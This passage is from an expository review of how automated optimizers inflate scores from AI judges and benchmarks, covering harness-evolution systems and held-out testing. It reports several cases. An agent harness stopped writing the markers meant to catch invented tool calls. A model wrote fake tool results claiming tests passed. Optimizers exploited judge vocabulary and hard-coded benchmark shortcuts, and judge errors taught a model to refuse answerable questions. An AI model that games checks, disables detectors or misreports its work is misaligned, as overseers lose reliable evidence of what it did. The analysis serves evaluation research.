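| Judge | Alone | With trained preambles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, used in training | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 |

With the unfamiliar judges, the gain was between half and three-quarters of the original. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with its own scale from 0 to 100, Command R+'s score rose from 58.3 to 61.8. GPT-4's score rose from 27.6 to 28.8, which is within the variation between runs.

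The tool's gain held on new questions, with new answering models, and under three new judges, but the people who rated the answers saw no difference. A developer without those human ratings would have good reason to trust the tool.

### An optimizer that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes similar failures in systems a company was using for contract review. One model repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept the versions that scored best. The agent decided whether each contract clause broke a rule, quoted the offending text and explained why. A judging model compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

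The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer was not given this information, but it found a prompt that made the agent wrap every explanation in a fixed passage full of those terms. This raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without any gain in precision.

Some of the newly accepted explanations may already have been sound. The same judge had earlier rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the new wording could have corrected some of the judge's mistakes. That would raise $t$, the share of right answers accepted, without making the agent better at its work. The figures are also rough, because each suite of this type had fewer than 20 cases. No single suite of that size could give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so either the number of explanations scored changed or the figures combine several suites.

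In another case, an optimizer revised the judge's own prompt to bring its marks for code quality closer to reference marks on a five-point scale. It replaced the judge's marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the surrounding software couldn't read, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt as the winner. Testing it on more code might well have confirmed the improvement, since a constant 3 does well wherever reference marks cluster near the middle.

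More data did expose another fault in the judge. The developers tuned its prompt on 15 directories of code until its mark exactly matched the reference mark 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the marks matched on only 51.9% of the full suite of 54. If the full suite includes those 15, as the paper's account suggests, the marks matched on 12 of them but on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting probably explains part of this fall, but the reference marks also changed. Senior engineers marked the 15 directories, while a model calibrated against them marked the other 39. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the tuning set, which it gives as 10 in one place. Even so, a developer who had checked the judge only on the tuning set would have greatly overestimated it, and any tool trained against that judge would have had far more errors to exploit than the developer expected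 from the 80% figure.

The extra directories helped because they came with reference marks that the judge hadn't produced. In the vocabulary case, extra contracts wouldn't have helped if the same judge had marked the explanations, because the favoured terms would have raised its marks there too.

### Code that removes the evidence

Code around a frozen model can also exploit a scorer by changing the records that the scorer reads. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own harness while its language models stay frozen. The system tests each new version and is more likely to build later versions from those with higher scores.

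In a side experiment, the team tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the harness added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have imitated a call. On each of three programming tasks, a version earned up to 1 point for avoiding this and up to 1 more if the model then used tools in all its calls, so the maximum average was 2.

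One version, number 96 in the archive, reached 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and deleting invented calls from the model's output. Another, number 114, reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes. Despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, it had stopped writing them and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them.

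The agent couldn't see the code that checked for invented calls. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when it could, so hiding the code reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. They give no rates, and the example comes from a single run. But it shows that selection by score can favor the version that disabled the detector over the one that partly fixed the problem. Testing on more programming tasks wouldn't have reversed the ranking, because the markers would have been missing there too.

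In *Harmony Harness* (2026), an automated search produced a similar result with program security. It found a harness that scored 100% on its 30 training tasks, up from the original harness's combined score of 46.7. Every program apparently worked and blocked every attack, but when the researchers inspected the winning runs, they found that the code was not secure.

### Why new questions can repeat the error

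A held-out test compares the gain on the training tasks with the gain on new ones. If the tool adds the same scoring error to both, the gains match and the tool appears to generalize, even if the agent's work has not improved. A larger test set measures the inflated gain more precisely but does not remove the error.

Some scoring errors disappear on new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, over 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They trained the answering models rather than tools, so their results apply to tools only by analogy. The judge used in training accepted a model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. The models had mostly memorized particular wrong answers that the judge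 accepted, and a held-out test would expose that as a fitting gap.

Preferences about the form of an answer did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Form doesn't depend on the question, so the model can use the same trick anywhere. Using a layout that a judge scores highly and filling a passage with terms the judge rewards are both tricks of this kind.

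A judge that wrongly rejects answers to one category of questions can also train a model to refuse that category. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Over six training runs with this judge, Llama learned to decline 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously got right. None of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the trained models gave the right capital for 94% of the questions they had refused. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. Using a majority vote of five judges as the reward led to nearly the same result, with the two models tested refusing 85% and 95% of the capitals, because the judges wrongly rejected the same kind of answer.

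Zhou shows how much training can exploit such shared errors. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, rewarding answers the model itself judged correct. The answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. A control run that instead rewarded correct answers produced no such inflation.

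After training, judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers, although none of them had supplied the reward. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55%, up from 44%. The effect depended on how often the model was wrong, as the limit of $1-a$ implies. When the model could reason step by step and got most problems right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points.

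Judging models make many of the same mistakes even before anyone optimizes against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the team calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as

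$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For these three judges, the result is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models (0.42 against 0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A very different judge therefore adds more evidence, though the small models were much less accurate.

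In the preamble study, four judging models from three companies rated the answers as improved. Two checks that did not use a judging model, an answer key and blind ratings by people, showed no improvement.

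## Agent software fitted to its benchmark

In harness evolution, one model repeatedly rewrites the software around another, and a program keeps the version with the best score. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, and it produced the harness that stopped writing the markers meant to catch invented tool calls. Many newer systems grade the agent's work against an answer key or by running tests, so a judging model's biases can do little to distort the score. But these systems still select versions by their scores on a small set of known tasks, and the software can end up fitting those tasks instead of the work they represent.

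A typical search goes through these steps:

1. The frozen agent attempts every training task with the starting harness, $H_0$.
2. The program saves the harness's code, the scores and a trace of each attempt, which records what the model wrote and what its tools returned.
3. A second model, the proposer, reads the saved files and writes one or more edited harnesses.
4. The agent attempts the training tasks with each new harness, and the program saves those results too.
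5. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 3 and 4, the program returns the highest-scoring harness, $\hat{H}$.

This search maximizes the agent's score on the training tasks, as an advisor's training does, but a proposer gets much more information than an advisor. Reinforcement learning gives the advisor one number per attempt, so the advisor has to produce a shortcut by chance before training can reinforce it. A proposer can read the questions and the marks together, find a pattern and write it into the code immediately.

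### Three systems that rewrite harnesses

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer the most freedom. Its proposer, the coding agent Claude Code, can read the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness, then rewrite the whole harness as a Python program. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The traces expose any quirks in the benchmark, but they also raised scores in a text-classification experiment, where the median harness scored 50.0% when the proposer could read them and 34.6% when it had only code and scores.

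*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to a skill, a document of instructions that the agent reads before each task. The proposer may make only a few edits at a time, and the program keeps them only if the score rises on a separate validation set.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AHE, a system that changes prompts, tools, skills and memory together. The proposer predicts which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break, and the next round's results decide whether the edit stays. The proposer can't change the verifier or swap the model, which blocks the crudest ways of raising the score.

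Meta-Harness and AHE both raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, Meta-Harness reached 76.4%, against 74.7% for the better of the two hand-built harnesses it started from. AHE took GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0%. These are training scores, because each team searched and reported on the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the code Meta-Harness evolved for text copied from particular tasks. Lin and colleagues moved the AHE harness unchanged to the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the starting harness, a difference of two repairs. It also used 12% fewer tokens.

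Lee and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much about overfitting. They say coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of brittle, hard-coded answers, and that anyone who reads the code can see overfitting.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both claims. Its method, HDA, starts from the gain on the training tasks, $\Delta S = \hat{S} - S_0$, where $S_0$ and $\hat{S}$ are the agent's average scores with the starting and the evolved harness. If a significance test can't distinguish the gain from noise, the analysis stops. Otherwise, a model acting as analyst builds two more harnesses, and a human reviewer checks both.

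The first, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, is the starting harness given as much computation as the evolved one uses. If the evolved harness calls the agent ten times per task, the starting harness might run ten times on each task and take a majority vote. If evolution added no computation, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the same as $H_0$.

The second, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$, is the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. The analyst reads the code, prompts and traces, looking for anything that raises the score by exploiting a pattern specific to the benchmark. These shortcuts include constant answers, lookup tables, rules that match particular strings and, less obviously, thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics. It then makes the smallest change that disables each one.

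If $S_{\text{scale}}$ and $S_{\text{neutral}}$ are the average marks with these two extra harnesses, the gain splits into three parts:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{(S_{\text{scale}} - S_0)}_{T} + \underbrace{(\hat{S} - S_{\text{neutral}})}_{O} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{scale}})}_{G}.$$

Here $T$ stands for test-time scaling, the gain from extra computation, not for a tool. $O$ is overfitting, and $G$ is what remains. The three add up to $\Delta S$ because the intermediate scores cancel.

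Ding and colleagues call $O$ a lower bound on overfitting, because the analyst can only disable shortcuts that it finds and can separate from the rest of the code. Shortcuts it can't disable stay in $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ and raise $G$, so $G$ is an upper bound on real improvement.

In one row of the results, Meta-Harness evolved a harness for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 48 repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The score rose by 27.1 points, or 13 repairs. HDA attributes 3 of those repairs (23%) to overfitting and 3 (23%) to extra computation, leaving a remainder of 7 (54%). If the starting harness completed $b$ repairs, the four versions compare as follows.

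| Harness | Repairs solved |
|---|---|
| Starting harness, $H_0$ | $b$ |
| Starting harness with matched computation, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ | $b + 3$ |
| Evolved harness without its shortcut, $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$ | $b + 10$ |
| Evolved harness, $\hat{H}$ | $b + 13$ |

So $T = 3$, $O = 13 - 10 = 3$ and $G = 10 - 3 = 7$. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and the team matched this by giving the original harness three attempts at each repair instead of two. The shortcut was a rule that triggered a warning to trim the patch once the model had added 12 lines or deleted 8. The proposer had derived those limits from past attempts, and repairs in this benchmark are usually short. Much of the remaining gain came from features that would help on any codebase, such as a message shown to the model when an edit command has changed nothing.

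### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of system, benchmark and agent, using 11 agents from the Qwen and Claude families. The training score rose significantly in 21 of the combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain in those 21 and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

The benchmarks differ so much that the overall averages describe none of them well. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, LiveMath asks multiple-choice questions about recent mathematical theorems, and CREATE rewards many varied answers to one creative question. The table therefore averages the shares within each benchmark separately.

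| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting (%) | Extra computation (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

Thirteen of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. If all four benchmarks counted equally, overfitting would fall to 44% and extra computation would rise to 22%. Assuming that half of any gain is false would therefore overstate the false share in software repair, and might understate it in a game with fixed rules.

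Counting gains from overfitting and extra computation together can also mislead, because only the gains from overfitting are metric inflation. On CREATE, Meta-Harness wrote a harness that asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for ideas 20 times per question, each time from a different angle. This produces more good ideas, which benefits a user who wants them. But the user pays for the extra calls on every question, and running the starting harness more often would have achieved 49% of the gain without any search. For Qwen3.6-35B, the starting harness beat the evolved one when both used the same amount of computation. These are reasons to report the price of a gain alongside its size.

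SkillOpt can't raise the score this way, because it edits a document and leaves the number of calls fixed. It achieved no significant gain on CREATE.

### A harness that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, a player chooses text commands to move around a simulated home and carry out tasks such as heating a potato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, to evolve a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the smallest models in the study. The harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code, and its score on the 50 training games rose from 0% to 100%.

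The finished program has a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, such as a countertop or dining table for tomatoes. The program matches fixed sentence patterns to find the object and destination in the instruction. It uses the microwave if the instruction contains "heat" and the sink if it contains "clean". It keeps track of what it has seen, breaks out of loops and picks the next command by rule, without ever calling Qwen3.5-0.8B.

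The 100% score therefore does not measure the agent's ability, since it would be the same with any other model or with no model at all. It does show that a fixed program can play ALFWorld, and that Claude Opus 4.8 knows enough about the game to write one. Some of that knowledge probably came from outside the search, because the program sends objects to the fridge when an instruction contains "cool", even though none of the training games involved cooling anything.

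This resembles the case of the advisor that works out the tax refund itself, except that here the frozen model doesn't even copy the answer. The developer can truthfully claim to have a system that plays ALFWorld, and it is cheap and reliable for anyone who needs only that. But it would be false to say that a better harness made a small model good at household tasks.

Testing on new games would not have revealed any of this. The program won 93.3% of 120 held-out games, even though most of them had task types or rooms missing from the training games. Ding and colleagues expect such programs to fail on unfamiliar tasks after even small changes, because the programs rely on exact wording and fixed patterns. This prediction is very plausible, but it comes from reading the code, and a set of reworded instructions would test it.

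All five harnesses that Meta-Harness evolved for ALFWorld won every training game, and HDA attributes 98% of their gains to overfitting. The harness for Qwen3.5-2B was a rule-based program that made no model calls, while those for larger models put similar knowledge into prompts, templates and rules. These results are evidence against the hope that coding models will avoid hard-coded solutions. The 503-line program is a coherent algorithm, as Lee and colleagues would predict, but a coherent algorithm can still work for only one benchmark.

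### The option that is always right

LiveMath contains a more ordinary shortcut. Some of its questions include the option "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven". He, Yu and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *LiveMathematicianBench* (2026), added this option to stop models from finding the answer by elimination or by plugging each option into the question. To choose it, a model should have to find the true statement among the other options and recognize that something stronger holds. But the option replaces the original correct answer, so it is right whenever it appears.

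Models without a harness to guide them tend to avoid this option. When He and colleagues tested models in this format, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The creators had meant to block shortcuts, but they introduced a new one that could greatly raise the score of any system that found it.

The option appears in 21 of the 35 training questions that Ding and colleagues used. A program that picks it whenever it appears, and otherwise guesses, would average 68% on those questions. All three systems found this shortcut. For one model, Meta-Harness wrote code that searches the options for the phrase and returns the matching choice without calling the model. SkillOpt wrote an instruction to treat the option as the agent's "working default", and AHE added a rule about it to the system prompt. AHE's read-only verifier did not prevent this, because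 picking the option requires no tampering.

The option also appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and is right in all of them. With Meta-Harness's code, Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71, so its held-out accuracy of 60% comes mostly from the trick.

The original SkillOpt study also used this benchmark, and GPT-5.5's held-out accuracy on it rose from 37.6% to 66.9% after one accepted edit. One rule in the resulting skill, which Yang and colleagues quote, tells the agent to rank options by strength and prefer a justified "stronger-result option" to weaker statements. They present it as the sort of general procedure a thoughtful person would write. The rule is sound advice for someone facing that option, but it is also what a proposer would write after noticing that the option was repeatedly correct. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints a blunter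 skill, which describes the option as the standard correct choice in many questions.

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) show how to tell the two apart without interpreting anyone's wording. They used another optimizer, Trace2Skill, to evolve a skill for Qwen3.5-9B and scored the held-out questions in two groups.

| Held-out questions | Without the skill (%) | With the skill (%) |
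|---|---|---|
| 53 with the recurring option | 11.2 | 71.5 |
| 71 without it | 52.7 | 43.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, but the model got worse at the questions where the trick didn't help. A skill that taught it to compare theorems should have improved accuracy on both groups of questions, or at least not lowered it. The same skill barely changed Claude Sonnet 5's average accuracy, because a gain of 6.6 points on the questions where the trick helped was nearly cancelled by a loss of 4.9 points on the others. We would need the same split for GPT-5.5 to know how much of SkillOpt's original 29-point gain came from better mathematics.

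### Held-out tasks and validation scores

Outside ALFWorld, Ding and colleagues found that the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the training gain in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases the evolved harness did worse than the original. One of the ALFWorld harnesses, for Qwen3.6-35B, also did worse on held-out games.

A common remedy is to choose the harness by its score on a validation set that the search does not train on. Ding and colleagues added this to Meta-Harness. The proposer saw each harness's average validation score but not the validation tasks or traces. They then compared the harness with the best validation score to the one with the best training score. Choosing by validation score raised held-out performance by an average of 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, and slightly lowered it on CREATE. Across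 all 16 cases, it improved performance in 10 and worsened it in 6.

This is roughly what we would expect if validation catches patterns found only in the training tasks but misses patterns found throughout the benchmark. LiveMath's recurring option is also correct in the validation questions, so a harness that exploits it passes. SkillOpt checks every edit against validation questions, yet HDA attributed 88% of SkillOpt's LiveMath gain to overfitting. Across the six benchmarks where Jin and colleagues logged token use, Trace2Skill's validation check accepted an evolved skill only for LiveMath and kept a short human-written skill for the other five.

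Ding and colleagues also report that, in 14 of 16 cases, the harness selected by validation score gained less on held-out tasks than the harness selected by training score gained on training tasks. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it sounds, because the training gain is the best of many scores on the tasks used to choose the harness. Some shortfall would appear even if no harness contained a shortcut.

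### Who decides what is a shortcut

HDA's percentages depend on a judgment about each piece of code. "Heat food in the microwave" is true in most kitchens, but it also helps an agent win ALFWorld, and Ding and colleagues count such instructions as overfitting. The limit on patch size is a similar case. Many engineers would advise keeping a bug fix small, but the exact limits are suspicious because they came from past attempts at this benchmark. AHE's rule for LiveMath is even harder to classify. As printed, the rule is to choose the recurring option if a statement stronger than the best of the other options is true, which is what the recurring option means. HDA still classes the entire 48.6-point gain as overfitting.

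The score differences measure the effect of removing a rule, but another reviewer could reasonably label the microwave rule differently. Ding and colleagues partly acknowledge this by asking the reviewer to consider the intended use. For a developer who will only ever use the agent in ALFWorld's simulator, most of the 89% would count as real improvement.

The judgment also affects the two bounds. $O$ is a lower bound only if everything the analyst disables is a true shortcut and nothing useful breaks. If a reviewer removes sound advice, $O$ is too high and $G$ is too low. If a shortcut is too entangled with useful code to remove, $O$ is too low and $G$ is too high, which is the case Ding and colleagues have in mind. In a program like the ALFWorld controller, where the object table, the sentence patterns and the choice of commands all depend on each other, the smallest change that disables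 the shortcut may also disable most of the harness.

Matching the computation is also approximate. On CREATE, AHE raised the average number of calls per question from 1.04 to 2.46, and the team compared it with three runs of the starting harness, which use more calls than AHE did. The 75% share for extra computation is therefore probably a little high. On LiveMath, suppose a harness answers 21 of the 35 questions by matching the phrase and makes five calls on each of the other 14. It averages two calls per question, so the analyst gives the starting harness two as well. Once the analyst disables the phrase matching, the evolved harness makes five calls on every question, so $G$ compares a harness making five calls with one making two.

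The parts of the gain are also less certain than the total. The significance test applies only to the total, and in the worked example $O$ and $T$ are each three repairs out of 48. If removing a rule had no real effect and three results changed by chance, all three would get worse one time in eight.

Luck in the search causes a larger problem, because HDA has no category for it. Suppose the agent always gets the same result on 28 of 48 tasks and has an even chance on each of the other 20. If a proposer writes 40 harnesses that make no difference, the best of them will score about five tasks above the average. HDA would count all five as $G$, because the winner has no shortcut in its code to disable and no extra computation to match. The significance test doesn't correct for this, because it treats the winner as if it were the only harness tried. Running the winner again on the same tasks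 would remove most of this luck.

This kind of fitting may explain the oddest SWE-bench results. Meta-Harness gained 4 repairs out of 48 with Qwen3.6-27B and 6 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. HDA found neither shortcuts nor extra computation in either harness, so both gains counted entirely as potential improvement. But on the 50 held-out repairs, both harnesses did worse than the ones they replaced.

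## What testing on unseen tasks shows

To tell whether a harness is better or just scored well by chance, a developer needs tasks that weren't used in the search. Developers usually get them by splitting the benchmark into three parts before starting.

The search may use everything about the training tasks, including questions, answers, scores and traces. The developer uses validation scores to choose between versions and decide when to stop, but keeps the validation tasks themselves away from the proposer. The developer uses the test tasks for one measurement, after every choice is final. Only the test tasks are held-out tasks in the strict sense. If the developer changes the tool because of a disappointing test score, those tasks have helped to choose a version and are now validation tasks.

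### How choosing the best version inflates its score

Suppose a search produces ten versions of a tool, and with each of them the agent has a 50% chance of solving any task. The developer scores all ten on the same 50 tasks and keeps the best. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50}$, or about 7.1 points, and the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected excess is therefore

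$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] - p \approx c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50}} \approx 0.109,$$

where $p$ is the true success rate, $n$ the number of tasks and $c_k$ the expected largest of $k$ standard normal draws. The winner should score about 61% and is really a 50% tool. With 60 versions, as in a typical Meta-Harness run, the excess would be about 16 points. With ten versions and 200 tasks it would be about 5.

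The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, that their scores vary independently, and that the agent has an even chance of passing each task. Real tasks are less random. If the agent always gets the same result on half of them and has an even chance on the rest, the standard error drops to 5 points and the excess to about 8. Real differences in quality between versions also shrink the excess, because the top score is then partly due to quality.

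A result in *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) closely fits the formula. The team ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming problems, where it chose the best of 15 versions based on one attempt at each of 15 tasks. The winner scored 73.3%, then 53.3% when the team evaluated it again. For 15 equal versions with a true rate of 53.3%, the formula predicts an excess of 22 points, close to the actual fall of 20. In late rounds of the team's own search, when the new candidates were no better than the old ones, a rule that accepts any rise in the average still counted 62% to 76% of rounds as progress.

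Running a version again on the same tasks removes only the luck in individual attempts. The version may also happen to suit those tasks and not others like them, which only new tasks can show. Both kinds of luck contribute to the fitting gap.

### Why a validation set wears out

Choosing the best version once makes a validation set slightly less independent, but reusing the set repeatedly and building each new version on the last result can do much more damage. A well-known trick on machine-learning competition leaderboards shows how. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers to 100 hidden yes-or-no questions. The sets average 50%, but a typical one scores about 4 points above or below that. The person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 54%, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The vote scores about 79% on those 100 questions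 and 50% on any others. The single best set would have scored only about 63% on the same 100 questions.

A harness search combines lucky changes in a similar way if it keeps every edit that raises the validation score and then edits the result. It is less efficient at this because most edits have some real effect and the proposer can't reverse an unlucky one. This can happen even if the proposer sees only the validation scores and not the tasks.

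Two methods from 2015 reduce the damage by limiting what the scores reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the reserved data. For each question, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the reserved data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserved answer with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. It also adds noise to the comparison, so that no single record has much influence on what the analyst learns.

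*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for competition leaderboards. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the trick above, most of the 100 submissions would then reveal nothing. An earlier proof rules out accurate answers to every query, but it doesn't apply here because the algorithm guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far. As *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out, the argument relies on the fact that everything the leaderboard has announced can be written down briefly. With so little information, a competitor can arrive at only a limited number of final submissions, and few of those will fit the hidden data by chance.

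These guarantees need far more data than agent benchmarks have. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the Ladder's error within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $M\epsilon^{-3}$ examples, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $M$ is the number of accounts one competitor holds. For one account and an error of 10 percentage points, this expression equals 1,000, while Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks. The worst case is rare in practice. Recht and colleagues found that years of tuning on ImageNet's test images had not visibly inflated the progress of later models. But that test set has 50,000 images, so the result offers little reassurance to a developer with ten validation tasks.

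### A flat result on 34 unseen tasks

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the three-way split to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark on which Meta-Harness and AHE had reported training scores. They used 45 tasks for training, 10 for validation and 34 for testing. They ran AHE without the component that looks for ready-made harnesses outside the benchmark, and started from a harness with only a bare command line.

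| Agent | Starting harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Each figure averages two runs, or 68 attempts, so the two changes in the table amount to about one attempt each.

A test of this size can detect only a large gain. Let $d_i$ be the change on task $i$, with the two runs averaged first. If $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of these changes, the standard error of their mean is $\sigma_d/\sqrt{34}$. Suppose again that half the tasks always come out the same way and the rest are coin flips. A coin-flip task then contributes a variance of 0.25 and a settled one contributes none, so

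$$\sigma_d^2 = 0.125, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{0.125/34} \approx 0.061.$$

A measured gain would have to exceed about 12 points to be significant at the 5% level. The true gain would have to be about 17 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would miss a true gain of 5 points seven times out of eight. Averaging the three models' results lowers the 17 points to about 10 at best, because all three were tested on the same tasks.

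The flat average is therefore good evidence against a large general improvement, but it does not rule out a gain of several points. This test would probably have missed a gain the size of AHE's original 7.3 points with GPT-5.4. The choice of harness was also unreliable, because a single score on ten validation tasks has a standard error of 11 to 15 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the search is prone to severe overfitting, but this claim is stronger than their data support. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the evolved harness raised the average success rate of a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose on unseen tasks. The results are at least as consistent with the search finding almost nothing as with it finding tricks that don't transfer.

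### Repeated sampling at the same budget

The same study asked whether the computation would have been better spent on the tasks themselves. Every method got a budget of five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement revises the previous attempt each time.
- Harness evolution improves one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling, a variant that the team introduced, rewrites the harness separately for each task.

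The table gives the average success rate of the three models on all 89 tasks. The agent had to judge its own attempts in the first column and could use the benchmark's tests in the second.

| Method | Without the tests (%) | With the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
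| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The second column overstates how well parallel sampling would work in practice. In that column, the method submits any attempt that passes the tests used for scoring, so 82.0% is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five tries. Users rarely have such tests for a new task. The first column is the fairer comparison, and harness evolution still comes last there. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after it revised its harness using only its own judgment.

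Comparing the methods at an equal budget on these 89 tasks also leaves out the main attraction of a better harness, which is that a developer pays for the search once and can use the result on thousands of tasks. Repeated sampling costs five times as much on every task. But reusing the harness is worthwhile only if it helps on tasks outside the search, and this study found no sign that it did.

The results were different in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, scored by how efficiently the player acts compared with people. Wang and colleagues started from a strong harness made for these games and let the agent rewrite it while playing, within a limit of 2,000 actions. Across the 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its play. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2 in the same comparison.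 The agents wrote small tools, including one that compares successive frames, and with these tools GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100. The gains were smaller on five simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.9.

Here the agent adapted its harness to one game and was scored on that same game. If the only goal is to win that game, the training task is the real task, so overfitting isn't a concern. The result shows that rewriting a harness can work well on a hard problem with plenty of feedback, but not that a harness written for one game would help with another.

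### Gains that carried over

Luo and colleagues found much better transfer. They kept Qwen3.6-27B frozen while Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its harness, on seven benchmarks with separate training and test tasks. The team first screened each candidate harness on a random subset of the training tasks. To pass, it had to run without technical failures, execute its new code, and beat the parent harness by at least 1.96 standard errors in a task-by-task comparison. Candidates that passed then ran on all the training tasks. The team took the version with the best training score and reported its result on the test tasks, with three attempts per task.

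| Benchmark | Training gain | Test score, before and after (%) | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6.3 | 36.1 → 45.4 | 9.3 |
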